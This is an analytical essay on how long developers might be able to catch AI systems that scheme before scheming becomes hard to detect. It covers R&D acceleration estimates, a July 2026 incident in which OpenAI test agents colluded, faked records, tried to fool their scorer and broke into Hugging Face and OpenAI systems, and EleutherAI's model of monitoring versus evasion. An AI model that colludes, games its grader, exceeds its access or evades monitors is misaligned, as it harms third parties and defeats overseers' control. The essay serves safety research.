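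Shlegeris bases this partly on how hard it might be for such a system to escape. He wouldn't be shocked if each attempt had only about a 1% chance of success, even at a fairly irresponsible company. If the attempts were independent, ten would give the system less than a 10% chance of escaping, and it would need about 69 for an even chance. The staff would probably notice the attempts long before then. But Shlegeris doubts that they could train the behaviour away, because current training methods need many examples to change what a model does.

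This is his main disagreement with Strawberry Calm, who expects scheming to disappear soon after developers catch it. Who is right depends on how many examples developers need to remove scheming and how hard companies try. A company that had caught a schemer ten times might have enough evidence to convince its staff but too few examples to fix the model.

Several people objected when Shlegeris made this argument online. One expected a clear demonstration of misalignment to bring a strong response from many governments. Others answered that companies under pressure could talk themselves into denying the problem, and that training against each known example might remove the visible signs without fixing the cause. Another commenter thought that schemers this weak would probably not pose a catastrophic risk. Someone replied that a schemer could do a lot of damage from inside the company by hacking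 its data centre and sabotaging the work there.

People may also disagree about what counts as obvious. Microsoft's chatbot Sydney threatened users and tried to manipulate one of them into not reporting it to Microsoft. One commenter took this as plain evidence of scheming. Another called it blatant misalignment but not scheming, because no one had seen Sydney behave well in training and badly in deployment.

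If Shlegeris is right, the window could span much more than three orders of magnitude of effective compute, because scheming would remain crude even in very powerful systems. An explosion would still shorten the window in calendar time. But developers would already have their warning, and would instead be short of time to build restraints and of willingness to slow down. A few extra months to detect schemers would do little for a company that had decided to deploy them anyway.

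### Schemers that can hide before they can take over

Greenblatt describes a more pessimistic case with two capability thresholds. Above X, schemers can reliably stay hidden while they wait for an opportunity. Above Y, which is much higher, AI systems could take over together. He assumes that schemers are fairly closely allied, so a weak one is content to let a stronger successor act. Developers could then study only the schemers below X, but the methods they developed would have to work up to Y.

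X is roughly where the window closes. Suppose Y is six orders of magnitude above X. AI systems would get from X to Y in four years at the ordinary pace and in one year during the explosion. At either speed, developers would have to apply lessons from crude schemers to systems six orders of magnitude more advanced, after catching few or no schemers in between. A slower pace would help if developers used the time to improve their oversight, since better oversight would raise X and bring it closer to Y.

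Lessons from schemers that get caught might not apply to hidden ones, because the two could differ in more than skill. The best substitutes for hidden schemers would be schemers just below X, but developers would miss many of these too. If a new training method produced a model that never seemed to scheme, developers couldn't tell whether the method had removed the scheming or made the model slightly better at hiding it.

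Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* gives a fictional example. A misaligned model called CoCo-Q never tries to take over, because no opportunity seems worth the risk of getting caught. Its developers never learn that it is misaligned, so they aren't careful enough with a more capable successor, CoCo-R, which eventually leads to an AI takeover. CoCo-Q hides successfully by doing nothing, which takes much less skill than sabotaging research or escaping. X could therefore be quite low if schemers are patient.

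Another safety researcher, in an exchange with Greenblatt, doubted that they would be, because a model would have to care only about taking over the world, identify with later models, and wait several generations for one of them to act. This researcher expected any tendency to scheme to change gradually between models, so developers could observe it well before superintelligence and apply what they learned from each generation to the next. Greenblatt agreed that developers will probably be able to study real schemers in advance. He called his own example relatively pessimistic, but thought even some of its features could cause serious problems.

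*Contra Collier on IABIED*, part of a debate over the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers might learn something useful from a weaker AI system that tries to take over and fails, but they still wouldn't have experience with a system strong enough to succeed. A reply objects that this conclusion depends on hidden assumptions that need defending. The disagreement is partly about the distance between X and Y, because lessons are more likely to carry over if Y is one order of magnitude above X than if it is ten. Nobody has measured either threshold. Y could even be lower than X, as in Shlegeris's case, and developers would then still be catching schemers when AI systems became able to take over.

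Greenblatt suggests training schemers whose goals conflict, since they would have less reason to wait for each other and might take more risks or accept deals. Researchers might then be able to study schemers capable enough to hide their scheming. But the researchers would need many different schemers, and capable models take a lot of compute to train. In a software-only explosion, these experiments would have to compete with capability research for a fixed stock of chips.

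## How fast the loop runs now, and how competent observed misbehaviour is

How much time developers have left depends partly on how far AI development has already come. Part of the acceleration has already happened if AI is speeding up AI research, and the period between crude and competent scheming has begun if developers have caught crude schemers. Companies and outside investigators published a good deal of evidence on both questions in the second half of 2026.

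### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic tracks the share of its research and development that its model Claude leads, a measure it proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model graded it on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task if it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

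By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Chan and colleagues give the starting point as 1% in March. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any of it.

The index has two weaknesses. Claude grades its own contribution, and the index measures Claude's share of the work rather than how much faster research goes. If the 26% had taken 26% of the staff's time, and Claude now did it instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

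The share of code that AI writes is easier to measure. Chan and colleagues report that at Anthropic it rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It will soon be useless for tracking further progress, because it can't go above 100%.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that until June, the agents in its research organisation ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

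An hour of an agent's time isn't necessarily worth an hour of a researcher's. Over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a tiny part of what agents produced. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more compute. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these figures, because the work agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

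### More code without proportionally more research

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that by the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic's engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as they used to, though this doesn't necessarily mean research became eight times as fast.

METR staff disagree about how much a rise in code output speeds up research. In the discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa, one commenter considered a simple case in which half of a researcher's work is coding and the other half can't go any faster. Even instant coding would then only double the pace of research and the amount of useful code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that the other work also got faster or that engineers now write code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Another commenter thought that teams were testing more product ideas in code but finding good ones about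 as often as before.

Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps them. METR (2026) reviewed one such survey at Anthropic and thought its sample too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence. It also noted that people are poorly calibrated on questions like these. Even reliable answers would leave the effect on overall progress unclear. After staff reported becoming about four times as productive, Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that making labour about five times as fast would be enough. The reported fourfold gain could therefore mean that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace or that it was far from doing so.

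### How fast the models are improving

It may be better to look at what the models can do than at the inputs. METR measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long skilled people take to do the same work. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them. GPT-2 could do tasks that took a programmer about two seconds, and GPT-5 could do tasks that took about three hours. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that this length now doubles about every four months, down from seven.

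Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR's tasks also have clear criteria for success, unlike much of research. Anthropic has tried to test judgement more directly by having Claude choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web reported that Claude's choices matched the researchers' 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

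Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which can keep rising after models have mastered some of its benchmarks, began to grow about 90% faster in April 2024. The feedback loop is very unlikely to have caused this speedup, since AI still wrote almost none of Anthropic's code nine months later. Epoch AI notes that the speedup coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. Faster progress by itself is therefore weak evidence that AI is causing it.

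The best attempt to separate the causes is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

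Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

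METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had helped start it in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's own statements were also not entirely clear. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators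 in the private version. In a separate review, METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

So acceleration has probably begun, at least at one company. If a doubling on the index means a doubling in effective compute, the two-year window in the earlier example would now last one year. It would last about 18 months at METR's low figure and about eight months at its high figure. But Anthropic's supply of chips was growing the whole time, so this isn't a software-only explosion.

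### Whether the loop could sustain itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., July 2026) gives a way to distinguish a temporary speed-up from one that would continue without more people or chips. For the speed-up to continue, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%.

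On their figures, tripling research effort triples the efficiency of software. The 15% threshold implies that this adds about eight points to the index, because eight 15% increases multiply research effort by about three (1.15⁸ ≈ 3.1). At the threshold, a company that tripled its research effort once would get models good enough to triple it again, and the loop would keep going by itself.

If each point raised research effort by 9%, the same eight points would only double it (1.09⁸ ≈ 2.0). That doubling would add about five points, raising effort by a further 54%. That increase would add about three points, raising effort by about 30%. Each round would be smaller than the last, so the loop would die out.

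A loop like this would still make progress faster for as long as the company kept adding people and chips. If *f* is the fraction of each proportional gain in software that comes back as extra research effort, a simple version of the result is:

pace with the loop = pace without it ÷ (1 − f)

With the 9% estimate, *f* is about 0.62 (ln 1.09 ÷ ln 1.15), and progress would eventually settle at about 2.6 times the pace that growth in staff and chips alone would produce. An *f* of 0.5 would be enough to double that pace. METR's finding is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold, in which a company's progress would slow down if it stopped adding staff and chips.

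Being below the threshold is limited comfort, because under the formula raising *f* from 0.5 to 0.8 would take the speed-up from two to five, and raising it to 0.9 would take it to ten. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate also predates GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2. Chan and colleagues think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. They want companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour, which would allow a much better estimate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking many such measures together, since none captures the effects of automation by itself.

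### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In the cybersecurity test, called ExploitGym, each agent got a piece of software with a known flaw and had to use the flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag, as proof of success. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

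Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that was unusually persistent.

The agents turned an internal service for downloading software into a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce any flag without solving the task. But they had read about the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent the next few days looking for ways to fool the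 scorer. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some agents gave up their own chance of success to gather information for the group.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project, and about 700 agents joined it, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. They obtained some private data and access to parts of the company's infrastructure. None of this helped them in the test, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got the flag.

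OpenAI's blog post and its OpenAI technical report give the following dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they see no need to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service; staff find that it has been compromised, make repairs and resume testing |
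| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 13–19 July | Agents turn to OpenAI's own network and gain control of a research cluster |
| 19 July | A security alert flags unusual use of credentials, and OpenAI investigates |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face, informs the company and goes public |

The attack went on for nine days before OpenAI's security monitoring caught it. Hugging Face had publicly reported a break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. The message boards had existed on and off for almost ten weeks. Staff had seen parts of the problem three times, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't understand what it meant.

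No agent raised the alarm, and investigators found only a handful that considered telling OpenAI, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Many recognised that attacking a real company was outside their task but carried on because other agents were doing it. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

### Whether this was crude scheming

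Scheming requires an unintended goal and deliberate concealment from developers. The incident clearly meets the first condition, because OpenAI didn't want its agents to cheat, work together or attack anyone, and many agents knew it.

Concealment is harder to judge. The agents researched extensively how to edit or fake the records of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained some faked output. These were small, easily noticed tests of the technique. The agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer, but Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst cases he describes, an agent proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description.

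A scorer is part of how a developer supervises its models, so one could reasonably call any attempt to fool it scheming. If scheming has to target people, most of the agents were misaligned without scheming, and only a few schemed. Either way, their behaviour was much closer to crude scheming than anything in the artificial tests described earlier, because nobody had set up the situation to see whether the models would misbehave. It doesn't fit the narrowest definition, on which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later, because the agents were trying to pass a test.

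The misbehaviour was crude because the agents wrote down what they were doing. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on this test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. Still, the agents' reasoning was so explicit that even a much weaker monitor would probably have noticed something.

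The incident therefore gives some reason to think that the window has opened. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents, involving all the major AI companies, in which agents acted against their developers' intentions. Many of these may not have involved concealment, however.

The delay in recognising the problem matters as much as the behaviour. An internal team first noticed the message board in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert of 19 July. If the window between crude and competent scheming lasted two years, a developer could absorb that delay. The same delay would use up almost a third of a six-month window, and a six-week window would have closed before the company understood what its agents were doing.

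OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Reinforcement learning had rewarded some of this behaviour, which fits Hobbhahn's suspicion about where most scheming comes from. When OpenAI later gave models the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, their tendency to compromise infrastructure during the test fell more than a hundredfold. Developers could do a lot about misbehaviour this crude. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and worried that it might be the last.

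### What cheating rates measure

Cheating is easier to measure than scheming. After the incident, for example, OpenAI reviewed one of its training runs and measured how often agents searched for hidden files or probed the limits of their tools.

Such figures aren't rates of scheming. An agent that can't fix a program might change the test so that the program passes, and then explain exactly what it did. That is cheating, but the agent has hidden nothing and may even have thought the change was allowed. If it instead reported that it had fixed the program, it would be much closer to scheming. A model can also scheme without cheating, for instance by doing every task properly while it waits for a better opportunity.

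Cheating rates help find crude misbehaviour, but a low rate is weak evidence of honesty because a competent schemer would avoid cheating whenever it suspected it was being tested.

### Amodei's forecast of a more dangerous group of agents

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used the incident to argue that little time remains in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development. Writing in September 2026, he worries that within 6 to 12 months (about March to September 2027) a similar group of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the possible damage would keep growing after that.

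The forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing at their accelerated rate and that models remain about as misaligned as the agents in July. The first assumption has some support. At twice the earlier pace, 6 to 12 months would bring as much progress as one to two years did before, or 1.5 to 3 orders of magnitude of effective compute in the earlier example. But nobody has shown how many orders of magnitude separate an AI that can break into one company from one that can control much of the internet, and Amodei gives no calculation.

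The second assumption is more doubtful. OpenAI had already found that ordinary safeguards make such behaviour much rarer, and it has since changed its training and now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in this kind of test. But Amodei is thinking of the whole industry, where one careless company would be enough, and he points out that similar, less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

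The agents Amodei describes wouldn't have to be competent schemers. A botnet on that scale would be obvious to everyone, and the danger would be that nobody could shut it down. This is close to the case that worries Shlegeris, in which AI systems become able to do enormous harm while their scheming is still easy to spot. If Amodei is right about the timing, the most urgent deadline may come before scheming becomes hard to detect.

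## Whether oversight would keep pace: a quantitative model and the current record

Developers can rely on AI systems for oversight only while most of those systems cooperate. *Dynamical models of AI governability* (2026), written mainly by David Johnston for the research group EleutherAI, models this dependence in equations. AI systems that help their overseers make the next generation easier to oversee, and systems that undermine their overseers make it harder, so either effect can compound. Johnston presents the model as a proof of concept and hopes that a later version could give early warning of a loss of control.

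### Cooperative and uncooperative labour

The model covers only the AI labour that goes into building more AI. It classifies this labour task by task as cooperative or uncooperative. If an AI system misbehaves on one task in twenty, 5% of its work counts as uncooperative.

"Uncooperative" is much broader than scheming. It covers any behaviour that later, better audits would flag as undesirable and that tends to reappear in later systems. Suppose a coding agent skips safety tests to save time and says so in its notes. If its developers train the next model on the transcripts and that model skips the tests too, this counts as uncooperative labour, even though the agent hid nothing. An uncooperative share of 25% would therefore not mean that a quarter of AI systems were schemers.

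People and cooperative AI systems produce some uncooperative labour by accident, for example by rewarding a model for results it got by cheating. EleutherAI calls this leakage. Leakage goes only one way, because careless work rarely makes a system more cooperative. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself, either because developers reuse old training methods or because AI systems deliberately pass on their traits.

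Meanwhile, people and cooperative AI systems look for misbehaviour and fix what they find by retraining the model or filtering its output. But misbehaviour becomes harder to detect, both because uncooperative systems work on evading the monitors and because AI development keeps getting larger, faster and stranger.

### The main equations

The uncooperative share of AI labour changes as follows:

q_u′ = γ · (F_u/F − q_u)

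F_u/F is the fraction of new production that is uncooperative. The share rises when this fraction is larger than the present share and falls when it is smaller. The fraction depends on three more equations:

G = k_cu·q_c + k_hu·q_h + k_uu·q_u

F_u = (1 − O_fix) · G

F = q_c + q_h + k_uu·q_u − δ · O_fix · G

Some of these letters had other meanings in earlier formulas. Here they mean the following, with EleutherAI's central estimates:

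- q_u and q_c are the uncooperative and cooperative shares of AI labour, which start at 5% and 95%.
- q_h is human labour divided by AI labour. It starts at 5 and halves whenever AI labour doubles.
- G is the uncooperative labour that would appear if nobody repaired anything.
- k_cu and k_hu are the rates of leakage from cooperative AI systems and from people, both 0.062.
- k_uu is how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour. A value of 1 means equally well.
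- O_fix is the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have both noticed and fixed, about 0.28.
- F_u is new uncooperative production, and F is all new production.
- δ (delta) is the fraction of intercepted work that developers throw away instead of turning to good use, 0.7.
- γ (gamma) is how quickly new production changes the whole pool, 1.75.
- The prime mark (′) means change per unit of growth in AI labour, where one unit is about 1.44 doublings.

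With these values, the share barely changes at first. G is 0.062 × 5.95 + 0.05, or about 0.42, and repair reduces it to 0.30. That is about 5% of the total production of 5.9, which is close to the starting share of 5%.

Now suppose AI labour has grown so much that human labour hardly counts. G falls to 0.062 × 0.95 + 0.05, or about 0.11, and repair reduces it to 0.08. But total production is now only 0.98, so about 8% of it is uncooperative and the share starts to rise. This happens without anyone becoming more careless, because people no longer do most of the work and so no longer dilute the uncooperative labour that reproduces itself.

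O_fix can change too, because monitoring and evasion compete:

b′ = F_m/F − ρ·b − b

s′ = ρ·b − s

e′ = F_e/F − e

F_m = c_m · (q_c + q_h/a_AH)

F_e = c_0·F + a_EM·c_m·q_u

O_obs = (b + s)/(b + s + e)

O_fix = s/(b + s + e)

- b is the stock of misbehaviour that developers have documented but not fixed, and s is the stock they have fixed.
- e is the stock of ways in which misbehaviour escapes notice. All three stocks are relative to total AI labour, so they shrink as it grows unless people and AI systems keep adding to them.
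- ρ (rho) is the rate at which developers fix what they have documented, 1.27.
- F_m is new monitoring, and c_m is how productive monitoring work is, about 1.
- a_AH is how good AI systems are at monitoring compared with people, allowing for how good each is at building AI. The central value is 1.
- F_e is new evasion. It includes c_0, the difficulty that arrives with every unit of new AI labour, which is about as large as c_m.
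- a_EM is how much evasion a unit of uncooperative labour produces for every unit of monitoring that cooperative labour produces. At the central value of 2, evasion has the advantage.
- O_obs is the fraction of misbehaviour that monitors notice, which starts at one half.

Developers have fixed about 56% of what they have noticed, and 56% of one half gives the 28% in the first set of equations.

### Measuring time by the growth of AI labour

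None of these equations contains a date. EleutherAI assumes that one common factor, Λ (lambda), sets the pace of all AI development. If A is total AI labour and A_u is the uncooperative part, then

dA_u/dt = Λ · A · F_u

dA/dt = Λ · A · F

AI labour therefore grows at the proportional rate Λ · F, and the uncooperative share changes at the rate Λ · (F_u − q_u · F). Dividing the second rate by the first gives the change in the share for each unit of growth:

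F_u/F − q_u

Λ has cancelled out. The model then multiplies the result by γ because developers also replace old systems. The uncooperative share follows the same path as AI labour grows, whether the explosion is fast or slow. Faster progress only reduces the calendar time this takes.

The model's reference point is parity, where AI labour equals human labour and removing the AI labour would roughly halve progress. Going from parity to ten times parity takes 3.3 doublings of AI labour. That takes about 1.4 years at 2.4 doublings a year, EleutherAI's central estimate, and four months at ten doublings a year. This is roughly the same fourfold acceleration as in the earlier worked example.

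These are doublings of AI labour, which aren't interchangeable with the doublings of software quality in the earlier calculations. AI labour can double because a company buys more chips, makes its software more efficient, or hands more of its work to AI systems. The estimate of 2.4 doublings a year lies between two rough proxies, the growth of AI companies' revenue and the growth of compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In a software-only explosion, AI labour would get no boost from additional chips, so software would have to improve faster to keep it growing at the same rate.

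### How large the uncooperative share becomes

On the central estimates, the uncooperative share reaches 10% at about ten times parity and eventually levels off near 25%. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high-risk, though it calls the line somewhat arbitrary. At 25%, by the model's equations, monitors notice only about a third of misbehaviour, down from half at the start. Oversight in this model weakens gradually. If scheming followed the same pattern, a growing share of it would go unseen, and the window between crude and competent scheming would have no sharp end.

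EleutherAI also ran many simulations that varied seven of the most uncertain quantities. In 35% of them, the share stayed below 10% in the long run. The table shows when the share first crossed 20% in the simulations that ended above that level.

| Simulations | AI labour at the crossing | Time after parity, at 2.4 doublings a year | Time after parity, at 10 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest quarter | up to about 2 times human labour | up to 5 months | up to 5 weeks |
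| Median | about 10 times | 1.4 years | 4 months |
| Slowest quarter | more than 200 times | more than 3 years | more than 9 months |

In the fastest tenth, the crossing came at about the time AI labour caught up with the developers' own, or earlier, so developers would get no extra time afterwards.

On the central path, the uncooperative share of labour would stay under 10% with roughly three times as much monitoring, or if developers repaired known problems about six times as fast. Repair has to increase more because developers can fix only the problems they have noticed. A sixfold increase in the repair rate raises the proportion of known problems fixed from 56% to 88%, and even instant repair would leave the uncooperative share at about 8%. The share would also stay under 10% if leakage were half the central estimate, or if uncooperative labour reproduced itself about 30% less effectively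 than cooperative labour.

The central path leads to the same outcome whether the uncooperative share starts high or low and however careful the human developers are, because cooperative AI systems keep leaking. This conflicts with Greenblatt's "Basin of Good Deference", where each generation makes the next more trustworthy. He could be right if trustworthy systems learn to make fewer mistakes, but EleutherAI's model excludes that possibility by holding leakage per unit of labour constant.

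### How much warning observed misbehaviour gives

Developers can't see the true uncooperative share, but they can count the misbehaviour they catch. EleutherAI used its simulations to test a simple rule of comparing the observed rate with today's level of about 2.5%.

| Observed misbehaviour | Chance of staying under 10%, judged at parity | Judged at five times parity |
|---|---|---|
| At or below today's level | 60% | 79% |
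| Above today's level | 29% | 22% |

The chance is 35% without any observation, so the rule is useful. It works even though uncooperative systems undermine the monitors, because the systems need time to develop ways to do this. Their misbehaviour usually shows up in the records before it has done much damage to the record-keeping.

A good record can never prove that things are going well, because for every simulation that ended well, another ended badly while its observed rate always stayed within two percentage points of the first one's. A bad record is more informative, because by parity about a third of the simulated paths were already more than a percentage point away from every path that ended well.

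Waiting for the better reading at five times parity takes 2.3 doublings, which is nearly a year at the central pace and less than three months at ten doublings a year. The median crossing of the 20% line comes only one doubling after that reading, which leaves about five months to respond at the central pace and about five weeks at the faster one.

Developers would also have to know how much work AI was doing compared with people. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) warns that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. A company could therefore misjudge how far along the path it was, even if it counted misbehaviour accurately.

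### Where the model could be wrong

Constant leakage is a doubtful assumption. As AI systems take on more ambitious goals, those goals will conflict with more of the constraints on the systems. An agent that has to win market share, for example, may have more reasons to break the law than one that has to score well on a benchmark. EleutherAI finds this argument compelling but replies that its estimates already come from tests with conflicting incentives, and it includes some very high leakage rates in its simulations. Leakage could instead fall if AI systems turned out to be more careful developers than people.

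Leakage might also fluctuate. When EleutherAI let leakage and self-reproduction vary over time, the chance of staying under 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and pattern of the swings. It fell because an unlucky period can do lasting damage, and a lucky one adds too little safety to make up for it.

The evidence for the model's inputs is also weak. The starting rate of 2.5% comes from OpenAI's monitoring of deception in ordinary use and from Google DeepMind's tests of AI agents in simulated coding and research. In the DeepMind tests, sabotage became much rarer when the situations were more realistic. The assumption that monitors notice half of all misbehaviour is based on artificial experiments, where catch rates ranged from about 30% to 90%, and on how often organisations detect their own security breaches. Johnston had no strong reason to set the evasion advantage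 at 2 instead of 10.

The most important guess may be that all observed misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI accepts that this isn't true today but expects it to become more accurate. If only a tenth of misbehaviour does, the uncooperative share ends at about 1.5% instead of 25%, and nearly all the danger in the central case disappears.

The model's starting point, with AI labour at a fifth of human labour, may already be out of date. If METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's twofold acceleration translates directly into the model's terms, AI labour at Anthropic was already about 80% of human labour. Parity would then be less than two months away at the central pace, instead of almost a year. But the same observed misbehaviour would then imply a lower leakage rate, about 0.047, and the uncooperative share would level off at a lower point, around 16%.

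The most important claim for the window, that the speed of progress cancels out, holds only if everything in the model speeds up together. In the model, companies replace their AI systems faster as AI labour grows faster. If people set the pace of replacement, for example by insisting on a fixed period of testing, old systems would stay in use for more doublings. If AI labour doubled ten times a year but companies replaced systems at the present rate, γ would fall from 1.75 to about 1.2, and the uncooperative share would change about a third more slowly with each doubling. This would recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

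An explosion would be much more dangerous if repair continued at human speed. EleutherAI calculates ρ by dividing the doubling time of AI labour (five months) by the time developers take to halve a known kind of misbehaviour (about four months in Anthropic's published audits). If AI labour doubled every 1.2 months and repair still took four, ρ would drop from about 1.27 to 0.3, and developers would have fixed 23% of known problems instead of 56%. In the model, the uncooperative share then keeps rising towards complete dominance. An explosion can therefore change the outcome as well as the timing, unless repair speeds up as much as AI labour does.

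The equations also work poorly when a large share of systems is uncooperative. A real company that saw misbehaviour rise to 25% might move most of its staff to safety work, and that many uncooperative systems might attack the overseers instead of just avoiding them. So the 25% is best read as a sign that things have gone badly wrong.

EleutherAI has evidence for only one of the model's predictions, which is that newer audits should find more misbehaviour than earlier audits did in the same older AI models. They tend to do so in Anthropic's published results. This is weak support, because any theory in which audits improve would predict the same thing. A more distinctive prediction is that observed misbehaviour will start to curve upwards as AI takes over more of the work, if developers don't increase their efforts to suppress misbehaviour.

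### The jump from Agent-3 to Agent-4

In the scenario *AI 2027*, oversight fails much more abruptly. An AI system called Agent-3 is honest only about things its training can check, but it more or less tries to align its successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 supervises Agent-4's training but can no longer understand Agent-4's internal reasoning. Agent-4 is adversarially misaligned. It holds back on some alignment research and plans to make the next system loyal to itself.

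EleutherAI estimates that Agent-4 provides about seven times as much effective AI labour as Agent-3. That is 2.8 doublings, which take four to six months in the scenario but would take about 14 months at 2.4 doublings a year.

To represent the jump, EleutherAI suddenly raises leakage to 0.9, so that nearly all the work of cooperative AI systems accidentally serves uncooperative ends. The uncooperative share is about 25% just before the jump, at ten times parity, and close to 100% by a hundred times parity.

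A jump this large would be hard to hide. Suppose monitors notice only a tenth of misbehaviour, and the share of systems that are uncooperative rises suddenly from 5% to 50%. Observed misbehaviour still rises tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%. The new uncooperative systems need time to develop better ways of evading the monitors, so the observed rate goes up before it comes down. *AI 2027* includes such a signal when probes of Agent-4's internal activity raise alarms as it thinks about deceiving the company. If the uncooperative share rose gradually to the same level, the observed rate might show no visible rise and fall, though EleutherAI had to assume that monitors notice only about 7% of misbehaviour to construct an example.

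Developers who recognised the signal would then have to make monitoring and repair far more productive. EleutherAI finds that, with leakage at 0.9, both would have to become 30 times as productive relative to the growth of AI labour to hold the uncooperative share at just over 10%.

In the version of the scenario where the company recovers, it returns to a more readable type of AI system, brings in more safety experts and devotes most of its compute to safety for three months. EleutherAI interprets this as a tenfold slowdown combined with about ten times as much safety work. The slowdown alone allows ten times as much oversight for each doubling. If the return on safety work grows with the square root of effort, ten times the work multiplies this by about three, for a combined factor of about 30.

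The match is striking but could easily be a coincidence. EleutherAI inferred all of these figures from a story, and the answer would be very different if leakage were 0.8 or 0.99. It is safer to conclude that high leakage could require far more than the threefold increase in monitoring that is enough on the central path, so a company needs to know how high leakage is before it decides how much to spend.

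### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Evidence about real oversight in 2026 is less clear-cut. According to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in its August report.

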